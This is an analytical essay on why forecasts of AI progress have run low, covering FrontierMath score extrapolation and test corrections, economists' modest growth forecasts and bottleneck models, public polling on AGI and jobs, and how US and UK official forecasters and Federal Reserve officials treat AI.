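The best score on FrontierMath rose from about 2% in late 2024 to 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. A straight line through the first two scores rises 38 percentage points a year and reaches 69% in September 2026. Extrapolating the odds, meaning the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved, gives a closer forecast. The odds rose from about 0.020 to 0.667 in the first year, a 33-fold increase. Nine more months at that pace would multiply them by about 14, to 9.1, which is a score of 90%. On these figures, most of the straight line's 25-point miss comes from extrapolating the score instead of the odds.

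But the result depends even more on where the trend starts. The 24% credited to the reasoning model o3 in December 2024 was OpenAI's own figure. When Epoch AI tested o3 itself, the best score was closer to 18.7%. The same calculation gives very different forecasts for September 2026 from each starting point:

| Score at the end of 2024 | Straight line | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 69% | 90% |
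| 18.7% (o3, Epoch AI's test) | 56% | 60% |
| 24% (o3, OpenAI's test) | 52% | 54% |

Switching to log-odds adds 21 points to the forecast that starts from 2%, but only two points to the one that starts from 24%. Starting from 24% instead of 2% lowers the log-odds forecast from 90% to 54%, a drop of 36 points, so someone who understood log-odds perfectly could still have made the lower forecast. The 90% forecast looks best in hindsight, but it assumes that the one-off jump from the first reasoning models would in effect happen again in 2026, which a forecaster had little reason to assume.

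The scores also come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI may have tested o3 on a subset of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. In November 2025, Epoch AI also let models write ten times as much text per problem. The biggest change came on June 12, 2026, when Epoch AI released a second version of the test after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected and five deleted problems in the main set, which originally had 300. The 40% score is from the old version and the 94% score is from the new one. Scores on the new version are higher across the board, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which gives 87% for Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

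Part of the apparent jump in ability came from correcting the test. In the extreme case where no model could get credit for any of the 128 faulty problems, a score of 40% on the old test would mean that AI had solved about 70% of the sound problems, and o3's 24% would mean about 42%. Extending that trend in log-odds gives about 85% for September 2026, not far below the actual 94%. The corrected projection is probably somewhere between 85% and the 54% in the table, since models could have received credit for some faulty problems.

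The errors may also have misled people who studied the test closely. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), a researcher ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the problems 32 times. It solved 29% of them in a single run and 46% at least once. The researcher then gave it 100 more attempts at each of ten problems that no model had ever solved, and it failed every time. Across all runs of all models, AI had solved 57% of the problems at least once. The researcher assumed that 10% of the problems had errors and concluded that another 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. Because 42% had errors, some of those problems may have looked impossible only because correct answers would have been marked wrong. Epoch AI also projected from the trend that scores would reach 70% in the first half of 2026, which was too low if scores on the new version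 are accepted.

Extrapolating scores in a straight line explains why forecasters underestimated progress on tests where AI started near zero. But it does not explain why they overestimated the result on SWE-bench Verified, where some argued that scores approach the maximum quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. It also does not apply to forecasts of revenue.

### Old models and reputations

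People can also underestimate AI because the models they know are out of date. AI companies usually reserve their strongest models for paying customers, and many people form an opinion of a chatbot and rarely check it again. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, someone whose impression is a year old is thinking of models that can handle tasks only a tenth as long as today's models can.

Old information explains only part of why forecasts have been too slow. Even forecasters have worked from old figures. The AI Digest survey first gave 55% as the top score on SWE-bench Verified and raised it to 71.7% several weeks later, after o3. Epoch AI found that some of the lower forecasts started from 55%. But someone whose information is always a year old should predict each milestone about a year too late, and AI researchers' forecast for the famous math problem was 28 years too late. Forecasters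 also missed when they had just seen the current score in the survey.

Reputation gives people another reason to be cautious. A forecaster who wrongly predicts something dramatic looks more foolish than one who makes the same mistake as everyone else. When Todd argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, many people accused him of buying into company leaders' hype. A professor or government economist who saw such reactions might well give a later date in public than in private.

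Concern for reputation could explain cautious statements by named people, but it doesn't explain the surveys and tournaments that make up most of the record well. The 2022 tournament rewarded accuracy, and survey respondents have little reputation to protect when their answers are reported only as part of a median. Incentives can also favor bold forecasts, since company leaders want to impress investors and writers may get more attention for startling predictions.

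Forecasters misjudged how much AI companies would worry about their reputations. Epoch AI found that many respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, the cybersecurity test, because evidence that a model could help with cyberattacks would attract scrutiny. Their forecasts were low partly because they were wrong about what companies would publish, rather than about what AI could do. Other respondents said that the test was hard, without extrapolating from its past scores.

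### Bias or bad luck?

Another possibility is that forecasters were right to be cautious and progress happened to be unusually fast. In March 2025, a reasonable person could have thought the seven-month and four-month trends equally likely to continue. Their middle estimate for November 2026 would have been around 15 hours, and 27 hours would not have greatly surprised them. A single estimate that was too low would not show that they had reasoned badly.

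Many of the misses share a cause, so forecasters have had few independent chances to be wrong. If everything that happens to AI in a year counts as one event, and unbiased forecasters are equally likely to be too high or too low, they would still be too low four years in a row one time in 16. The actual record is less one-sided than that, since forecasts for 2025 were mixed. But forecasters had thought some results very unlikely, and bad luck should rarely produce misses that large. For example, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard.

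If forecasters were unbiased but unlucky enough to miss a sudden change in the trend, their errors should cluster around the change and then go in both directions once the new trend is public. Biased forecasters should keep missing in the same direction. Todd's forecasts became more accurate after the end of 2025. But LEAP's median expert still underestimated progress in programming in December 2025, and so did Ajeya Cotra in early 2026, despite having done so well the year before. Both had more than a year of evidence for the faster trend, so those misses look more like bias.

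Another test of bias is whether a forecaster's revisions are predictable. Forecasters who can predict that they will move a date earlier next year should move it now. The AI Futures Project passes this test fairly well, because it has moved its dates in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would arrive before 2029. By November 2026, as Lifland and colleagues report, everyone in the group expected it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. That latest change was large, but a single large change in response to surprising news isn't a sign of bias the way a long series of small changes in the same direction would be.

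In the AI Digest survey, the ranges that respondents gave around their forecasts were about wide enough for the test scores but too narrow for revenue, which suggests overconfidence about revenue in particular. But fewer than half of the respondents gave usable ranges, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

In any field, exponential growth bias should cause the largest errors where growth is fastest and forecasts reach furthest ahead. Researchers could test for it by giving some forecasters a chart with a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth is a straight line, and others an ordinary chart of the same data. If the bias matters, the first group should give higher forecasts. Forecasts from 2016 are evidence against the bias as the main cause, because they were not too slow even though people were no better at imagining exponential growth then.

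The evidence suggests that changes in the trend caused many of the misses up to early 2025, and that reasonable forecasters could have made them. The low forecasts of late 2025 and 2026 are harder to excuse. Assuming faster progress than forecasters now predict makes sense if they are biased, but would create a new error if they were just unlucky. Something like this happened after o3, when an Epoch AI researcher wrote in May 2025 that FrontierMath scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. They did not, and the researcher later blamed the mistake partly on making too much of o3.

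## Why forecasts of capable AI go with modest growth forecasts

Many economists expect AI to become much more capable by 2030 but the economy to grow at close to its usual rate. If they are underestimating AI, as most forecasters have done, correcting that mistake alone would barely change their growth forecasts. The best evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey that collected forecasts of AI and of the economy separately.

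### What economists expect

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Its respondents were 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It took eight hours on average, and most of the 4,866 invited experts did not complete it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the survey's list of famous economists. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and location made little difference.

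Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. A capability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, but companies don't have to be using it.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | Median growth forecast, 2025–2029 | Median growth forecast, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | 39% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
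| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days; driving anywhere a person can | 47% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | Better software work than any freelancer; years of research in months or days; housework and factory work by robots | 14% | 3.3% | 3.5% |

Economists' overall growth forecast, without assuming any scenario, was 2.5% a year for both the medium and long run. That is higher than the typical forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters, 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, but barely above the 2.4% average of the previous five years.

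The growth forecasts for the rapid-progress scenario are more surprising. In that scenario, AI can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive, yet the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s, about 15 years after AI reaches that level. The figure for 2025–2029 is less informative because that period ends before the date the scenario describes.

The widely quoted figure of about 4% growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress is the median forecast of economists and AI experts combined. The AI experts alone, from companies and policy organizations, gave a median of 5.3%, and a quarter of them gave 10% or more. Even so, no group's median came near the 30% growth threshold for transformative AI.

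These numbers let us estimate how much economists' growth forecasts depend on their views about AI. By November 2026, METR's time horizon of up to 27 hours was well past the one-day software jobs in the slow scenario. Suppose an economist responded by ruling out slow progress and giving moderate progress a 60% chance and rapid progress 40%. Averaging the medians in the table with those weights gives growth of about 2.9% for 2025–2029, up from 2.5%. Even if the economist were certain of rapid progress, the forecast would rise only to 3.3%.

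A later survey suggests that real forecasters behave this way. In February 2026 the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the same questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but also forecast growth of 2.5% for 2025–2029. The two surveys sampled different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind about AI without changing their growth forecast. But someone who did could expect extremely capable AI and still see no reason for interest rates to be much higher.

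### What the experts disagree about

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the wide range of published growth estimates largely to disagreement about AGI, which AI researchers anticipate and most economists do not. Karger and colleagues used variance decomposition to test a similar claim by the economist Tom Cunningham and reached the opposite conclusion.

The researchers asked each person for a median growth forecast, a low value that growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high value it had a 10% chance of exceeding. Each person answered twice, once overall and once assuming rapid AI progress. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of answers, then used each person's probability of rapid progress to infer what that person expected if progress was slow or moderate. They pooled everyone's curves into one wide distribution and split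 its variance, which measures how spread out the possible outcomes are, into four parts.

| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
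| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in economists' growth forecasts arises because individual economists are very unsure how fast the economy will grow. Of the disagreement between economists, about 98% is about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI. Disagreement about AI's capabilities accounts for only 0.3% of the variance. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* quotes a summary that puts this figure at 5.2%, but nearly all of that 5.2% is economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

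The method could have given a different answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. If progress is rapid, one expects growth of 8% and the other 6%; otherwise, both expect about 2%. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%. In that example, differences between scenarios account for 89% of the variance.

Economists disagree about how likely each AI scenario is, despite the 0.3%. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. These differences hardly affect their growth forecasts because they think the scenarios would lead to similar growth. For example, a quarter gave rapid progress at least a 20% chance, and a quarter gave it less than 7%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, the gap between 7% and 20% changes the forecast by only 0.13 points. Economists' forecasts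 for growth under rapid progress differ much more, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

The decomposition probably understates disagreement about AI somewhat. Because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios, it counts economists' disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement about economics. People may also have imagined different things when they read "rapid progress". According to Karger and colleagues, those who departed from the description mostly assumed that AI would be faster at cognitive work and slower at robotics. Anyone who assumed this was forecasting growth in a world where physical work still needed people.

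Cunningham could also be right about the public debate. The survey may have included few people with the most extreme expectations for AI, and someone who expects AI far beyond the rapid scenario disagrees with most economists about technology as well as economics. The survey prominently displayed historical growth data, which may have pulled forecasts toward past rates. The survey is good evidence of what economists believe, but not of whether they are right, since nobody has a record of forecasting growth in a world with such capable AI.

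### How bottlenecks hold growth down

Economists most often explained their forecasts by pointing to slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably, because companies had to reorganize around them. Economists also cited shortages of chips and energy, an aging population, trade wars and policy responses to AI. The survey had included a reminder that regulation and social norms could delay the use of AI.

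Slow adoption explains modest growth in 2030 better than in 2050, when companies will have had 20 years to adapt. Bottlenecks could explain both. Suppose that renovating a house takes one day of design and paperwork and two days of plumbing and wiring. If AI makes the design and paperwork ten times faster, the job takes 2.1 days instead of three, and a crew can finish 43% more houses. If AI makes them instantaneous, the crew can finish 50% more. After that, the crew can't finish any more houses until something speeds up the plumbing and wiring, however much AI improves.

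Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, while output of all other tasks stays the same. GDP is then multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below one, every task is essential. They prefer a value of 0.3, and a value of 0.5 gives the same 50% gain as the renovation example.

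| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | GDP multiplied by (σ = 0.3) | GDP multiplied by (σ = 0.5) | Extra annual growth over 20 years (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.04 points |
| Half of all paid labor (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 0.9 points |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 6.6 points |

The middle row is roughly what Jones and Tonetti expect from automating all cognitive work. If that automation took 20 years, it would add 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, about as much as economists in the survey expect from rapid progress. So the economists' forecasts are at least consistent with a standard economic model, and they could make them without doubting what AI will be able to do.

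History gives the argument some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that freezing automation at its 1950 level would have eliminated 87% of the growth since then in total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined). Yet this automation produced only ordinary growth, because people still had to do the remaining tasks. To make the estimate, they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines took over and when. They call this a "heroic measurement", and their conclusion is sensitive to ChatGPT's answers. In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but if automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum falls to 0.1 points.

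Other researchers emphasize particular bottlenecks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, people will keep working however much computing power exists. But the existence of such a task is an assumption, and the robots in the rapid scenario would leave few candidates. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that the last bottleneck will be checking AI's work, even if AI does 99% of everything else. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

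These examples show that growth can't continue forever if a bottleneck remains, but not that it will be modest in the meantime. In the table's last row, people still do 5% of the work, yet GDP more than triples. If people did only 1%, GDP would rise about sevenfold, or by an extra 10% a year if the change took 20 years. Someone who expects modest growth for decades therefore has to believe that a large part of the economy will remain hard to automate for that long, or that adoption will be very slow.

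The formula also holds the output of the other tasks fixed, so it leaves out the growth that would come from people moving into the remaining work when AI takes over their jobs. If AI took over cognitive work, some former office workers would presumably learn plumbing or care for the elderly, which would ease the bottleneck. Others might leave the labor force, as economists in the survey partly expect.

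### How growth could accelerate

Growth would accelerate if AI produced more output and some of that output paid for better AI. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of this process and found that fully automating production would greatly raise growth, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up the shift to faster growth but might not cause it alone.

Jones and Tonetti's own model shows why growth depends so much on automating the last tasks. In the model, research spending produces ideas, but new ideas get harder to find. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, raising it by another 1% takes eight times as much research spending. Growth in ideas can speed up only if spending rises more than eightfold with each doubling.

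The model produces either slow or explosive growth, depending on whether any work remains that only people can do. In the version that continues past trends, if people still have to do some essential tasks, a doubling of ideas makes them only 41% more productive, so research spending can't keep up for long. If machines do everything, the same doubling makes them about 17 times as productive. Output rises at least as much, and research spending rises with it, so each doubling of ideas comes faster than the last.

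When Jones and Tonetti ran the model with automation continuing at its historical pace, growth reached only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 were 13% above their existing trend. When they assumed instead that machines throughout the economy improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passed 6% by 2030 and approached 10% by 2040. In this second case, income became infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always needed people. Real incomes can't become infinite, so growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

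*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) found that an explosion could come much sooner. Its model includes several research sectors, so better software can speed up hardware research, for example, and higher output can finance more research in every sector. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation that follows recent trends in AI, complete automation of software research and just 5% automation elsewhere led to an explosion within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent it as long as task automation advanced quickly enough.

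The best response from economists who emphasize bottlenecks is that research has bottlenecks too. An AI that designs a thousand chips or drugs a day still has to wait for factories and clinical trials, which automating software research does not automate. Davidson and colleagues' result depends on fully automating software research, and Jones and Tonetti's model shows how much the effects of automating almost all tasks can differ from those of automating all of them.

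In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) offers some of the best responses to Jones and Tonetti. Coey points out that they treat new ideas as improving all tasks at once, when companies would have an enormous incentive to work on the bottlenecks. If AI made everything except wiring nearly free, wiring would be the most valuable thing to automate. Coey also suggests treating AI as a new kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment, because the slow improvement of human labor is the main limit on growth in their model. But Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building models with them.

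Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, partly because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. The post says the fastest growth Jones and Tonetti consider for that year is 13%. The disagreement is partly about AI progress, because it depends on how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks. It is also about whether bottlenecks are a fixed feature of the economy or problems that AI will help to solve.

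The bottleneck argument seems to show that superhuman software engineering alone need not transform the economy. It supports a forecast of 3.5% growth in the late 2040s much less well if AI can also do research and robots can do most physical work. Economists who make that forecast need to explain why companies would not use such machines widely after 15 years, and regulation or public opposition seems a more likely reason than a shortage of tasks that machines can do.

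### AI's measured effect so far

Productivity data do not yet show which of these accounts is right. In an early 2026 review, Karger and colleagues concluded that AI's effect on the whole economy was still hard to separate from normal fluctuations. The most striking result they cite is that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. A Danish study found similar declines, but they were not strongly linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI, so something else may have caused them.

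AI could easily raise productivity by a useful amount without the change being visible in national statistics. By Todd's figures, people did about 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025. If AI made that work a third more productive, total output would be about 1.9% higher. Spread over three years, that gain would add about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, roughly as much as the information technology boom of the late 1990s. But total factor productivity rose by 3.8% in one recent year and fell by 1.1% in the next, so it would take several years for a change of 0.6 points to stand out.

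Researchers have estimated AI's effect on growth by adding up the tasks it could speed up. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got about 0.7 points, ten times as much. Both figures depend heavily on which tasks the researchers include and how quickly they assume companies will adopt AI, so neither is a measurement like a test score.

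More data will help answer some of these questions sooner than others. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, economies that eventually explode and economies that eventually stagnate are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so another decade of 2% growth would not rule out a later explosion. But their faster simulation has growth above 6% by 2030. If growth is still near 2.5% in 2030, that simulation will have been wrong, even if AI can do everything the rapid scenario describes.

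## What the public and governments expect

Many people expect AI to match human intelligence by the end of the 2030s, and most Americans expect it to eliminate jobs. Yet the official forecasts that US and UK lawmakers use for their budgets assume AI will add only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. This contrast is weak evidence that the public takes AI seriously and governments do not, because poll answers depend heavily on the question asked, and official forecasters follow rules that exclude much of what they may believe from their forecasts.

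### When people expect human-level AI

The polling company Public First found that 55% of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, almost unchanged from 56% a year earlier. In an older Public First survey, the average date people gave for human-level AGI was between 2023 and 2029. But in a survey of 1,026 Swedes by the Umeå University sociologists Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), only 28.4% expected AGI.

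The questions differ, so these figures don't show that Swedes are unusually skeptical or that expectations have fallen. Someone who doubts that AI will ever match people can say no if a pollster asks whether it will, but may still name a date if the pollster asks when.

The Swedish answers also suggest that people don't use these terms consistently. Of the six developments in the survey, respondents were most likely to expect medical breakthroughs (82.6%), followed by mass unemployment (40.9%). AGI came last, behind even superintelligent AI that people cannot control. It is hard to see how AI could far exceed human abilities without first matching them, so many respondents were probably judging how plausible each description sounded. At least 12.5% of the sample expected mass unemployment but not AGI, which is easier to defend because AI could displace many workers without matching people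 at everything.

Whether the public expects slower progress than experts also depends on the question. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* (2019) reports that Americans gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform the typical person at nearly all economically relevant work by 2026. Respondents with computer science or engineering degrees gave somewhat later dates. In a similar survey that GovAI cites, the median non-expert gave a 50% chance by 2039 and the median expert by 2061. In LEAP's recent results, by contrast, the public sample expected AI to reliably handle eight-hour tasks seven years later than the experts did.

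One explanation is that many people take "human-level" to mean something like a fluent chatbot, while a question about eight-hour tasks makes them think of current systems' mistakes. The public may therefore underestimate specific abilities while giving early dates for AGI. The date of 2026 was right by Jensen Huang's definition of AGI and wrong by the stricter one that Marcus and Brundage use, but it now looks like a better forecast than 2061.

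### What people expect AI to do

More Americans expect AI to hurt the country than to help it. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, and 17% expected a positive one. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten said that AI would reduce the number of jobs. Most of the 2,064 adults CBS News (2026) and YouGov interviewed in May also expected job losses.

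People who expect AI to reduce jobs don't necessarily expect it to transform the economy, since they could be thinking of some call center workers or of nearly everyone. Most respondents to Halperin's survey expected AI to add only about half a percentage point to annual growth, so the public seems to expect AI to be bad for workers without making the economy grow much faster.

Polls disagree about whether young people are more pessimistic about jobs than older people. Quinnipiac found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic, while CBS News found six weeks later that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect losses. Gallup (2026) partly supports Quinnipiac's result. Its annual survey with Bentley University found that Americans' attitudes toward AI had become less favorable after two years of improvement, with the largest decline among young adults.

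Gallup also asks whether AI does particular tasks better or worse than people. Helping students with homework was the only task for which the share saying "better" rose, from 26% to 29%. AI improved greatly over the same period, so these opinions probably depend more on how people feel about AI, or on the few systems they have tried, than on what the best systems can do. In the Quinnipiac poll, a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. They were admitting that they had underestimated it, although the pollsters had no record of their earlier expectations.

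### Beliefs and behavior

Poll respondents have nothing at stake in their answers and may not act on them. Quinnipiac found that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it worsened.

Saving is a poor test of whether people act on their expectations about AGI. A 40-year-old accountant who expects AGI in ten years might save more, out of fear of losing their job, or less, out of confidence that everyone will be rich. If they thought the two outcomes equally likely, they might not change their saving. An economist who looked only at the accountant's bank balance could not tell which outcome they expected, or whether they had thought about AI at all.

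Career choices are more informative, because long training is worthwhile only if the job still exists at the end of it. A student who expects AI to outperform radiologists within ten years has a good reason not to train as one. But students also avoid occupations that are hiring fewer people today, so a fall in applications would not necessarily reflect their expectations about AI.

Voting depends on priorities as well as opinions. In the Annenberg survey, 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reaches a similar conclusion in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. Yet at the end of 2025, fewer than 1% of Americans named technology as the country's top problem. A voter can want stricter rules for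 AI and still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration, so politicians have less reason to act than they would if the 65% voted on AI.

### What official forecasters assume

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, expects AI to have little effect on economic growth. CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026), published in February, projects growth of 2.2% in 2026 and 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. CBO (2026) expects wider use of generative AI to raise productivity growth and an aging population to hold back the supply of workers. According to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, AI adds 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

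The rest of the forecast describes a normal economy too. Unemployment settles at 4.2%, and the ten-year Treasury yield is 4.4% in the 2030s. Wages and salaries stay at about 42% of GDP, while domestic corporate profits fall from 11.3% to 10%. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, profits would probably take a growing share.

However, the small effect may not mean that the CBO expects AI to improve slowly. According to Quartz, the agency based its estimate on "generative AI applications currently in production". Such an estimate leaves out better future applications, so an economist who expected AGI by 2030 could agree with it. The economic forecast also reflects developments only up to December 3, 2025, so it misses a year of rapid progress.

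The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official forecaster, published more recent figures on October 28. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) puts AI's contribution at 0.2 points a year by the medium term and average GDP growth at about 1.5%. The OBR made the same 0.2-point estimate in November 2025. It also considered a contribution of up to 0.8 points, although Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) notes that most of the gains would probably come in the second half of the decade.

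| Assumption | GDP growth per year | AI's addition to annual productivity growth | Extra output after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US forecast, 2027–2036 | 1.8% | 0.1 points | 1% |
| UK forecast, to 2031 | about 1.5% | 0.2 points | 2% |
| Most optimistic UK estimate for AI | about 2.1%, if the rest of the forecast is unchanged | 0.8 points | 8% |

Even the most optimistic of these assumptions is below the 2.5% growth that economists in the Karger survey forecast for the United States, although the UK economy normally grows more slowly than the US economy.

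The OBR is waiting because the productivity data are ambiguous. Only 30% of UK businesses reported using AI in September 2026, up from 15% two years earlier. Output per worker in information and communication grew by 7.6% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, compared with 5.6% before the pandemic. But growth also sped up in hotels and restaurants, where AI probably matters less, and slowed from 2.5% to 0.3% in finance, where it should matter a good deal.

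The 0.2 points that the OBR assumes AI adds to annual productivity growth would be hard to detect, because productivity measurements are uncertain by more than that. In September, the UK's statistics office changed how it estimates working hours. This raised its estimate of productivity growth between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% a year to 1%, a revision three times as large as AI's assumed contribution. The change affected output per hour much more than output per worker, so the country was no richer than before.

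Most people who forecast AI's abilities have underestimated them, while the OBR's productivity forecasts after the financial crisis were often too optimistic. It lowered its medium-term forecast in November 2025 because it had underestimated how long the causes of slow growth would last. It therefore has good reason to want evidence in the productivity data before predicting a boom.

Trump administration officials are more optimistic than the CBO. Lawder and Cowan reported that they predicted growth of 3% to 4% for 2026, at a time of rising investment in factories and AI data centers. Building data centers adds to GDP whether or not the AI in them raises productivity, so a high growth forecast doesn't necessarily reflect optimism about AI. Douglas Elmendorf, who directed the CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square that he would assume a bigger boost from AI than the agency does, but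 added, "I don't think anybody can know."

### Central bankers and the natural rate

Officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, often talk about AI. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, the president of its St. Louis branch cites recent remarks on productivity by at least five colleagues. The officials disagree mainly about what AI means for interest rates.

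One side expects AI to raise the natural rate of interest, or r-star, the real short-term rate that should hold once temporary shocks have passed. People who expect higher incomes want to spend some of that money now, and companies want to borrow for new equipment, so demand for loans rises. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy* (2026) that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". Bloomberg's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026) reports that Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, had made a similar argument 11 days earlier.

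Kevin Warsh, then President Trump's nominee to lead the Fed, drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that the AI boom supported lower rates. GlobeSt's *Debate Over AI Growth Pits Fed Exec Against Trump's Pick for Chair* (2026) quotes him calling the boom "the most powerful wave of productivity growth in modern times". The usual reasoning is that companies that can produce more with the same workers have less need to raise prices, so the central bank has less inflation to fight.

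AI can raise r-star, the neutral real interest rate, and lower inflation at the same time. When the economy is otherwise in balance, the Taylor rule, a common formula for setting interest rates, adds together r-star, inflation and half of the gap between inflation and a 2% target. With r-star at 1% and inflation at 3%, it gives a rate of 4.5%. Suppose AI raises r-star to 2% and lowers inflation to 2%. The formula then gives 4%, so under the rule the central bank should cut rates even though r-star has risen. But if inflation would have returned to 2% without AI, the rate would have fallen to 3%, so AI has made it one percentage point higher.

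Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. Barr doubts that greater efficiency will lower prices soon, and Mena and Towfighi, in *Trump's Fed pick says AI could push down interest rates soon*, describe the disagreement as one about the short term. But in a speech that the Federal Reserve published in March, Barr expected AI to contribute to strong productivity growth, perhaps after significant disruption to the labor market.

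The official most optimistic about AI's benefits wanted lower short-term rates, so a low policy rate would not be evidence that central bankers doubt AI. Their optimistic statements also don't show that they expect transformative AI, since a "wave" the size of the information technology boom would add well under one percentage point a year to growth.

### Words, budgets and laws

Elmendorf called Congress "definitely behind" and said he had seen no sign that it was addressing AI's effects on taxes and spending. A bill to make companies report AI-related layoffs had stalled in a Senate committee. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program that retrained workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, served about 107,000 people in 2021, but Congress let it lapse the next year. Elmendorf would revive it and open it to people who lose their jobs for any reason.

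Calls for international oversight of AI are weak evidence about what governments assume in their fiscal plans. A government may reasonably want safeguards against a disaster it considers unlikely, just as it may prepare for a pandemic without including one in next year's growth forecast.

The UK allows a more direct comparison, because its official projections include one technological change and omit another. The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) projects that revenue from fuel duty and other taxes linked to carbon emissions will fall from 1.6% of GDP in 2030–31 to 0.5% in 2075–76, mainly because drivers will switch to electric cars. The government has already announced a mileage charge on those cars to recover some of the lost revenue.

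The same publication includes a scenario in which AI halves wages and salaries from 40% to 20% of GDP. The average tax rate on that income is 46%, compared with 27% on profits, so the shift from wages to profits costs the government revenue worth 3.8% of GDP, more than three times the loss from carbon taxes. But the OBR treats this as an illustration, and its main projection keeps the wage share constant for 50 years. The main projection includes electric cars because the government has set dates for ending sales of petrol vehicles, but there is no such timetable for AI.

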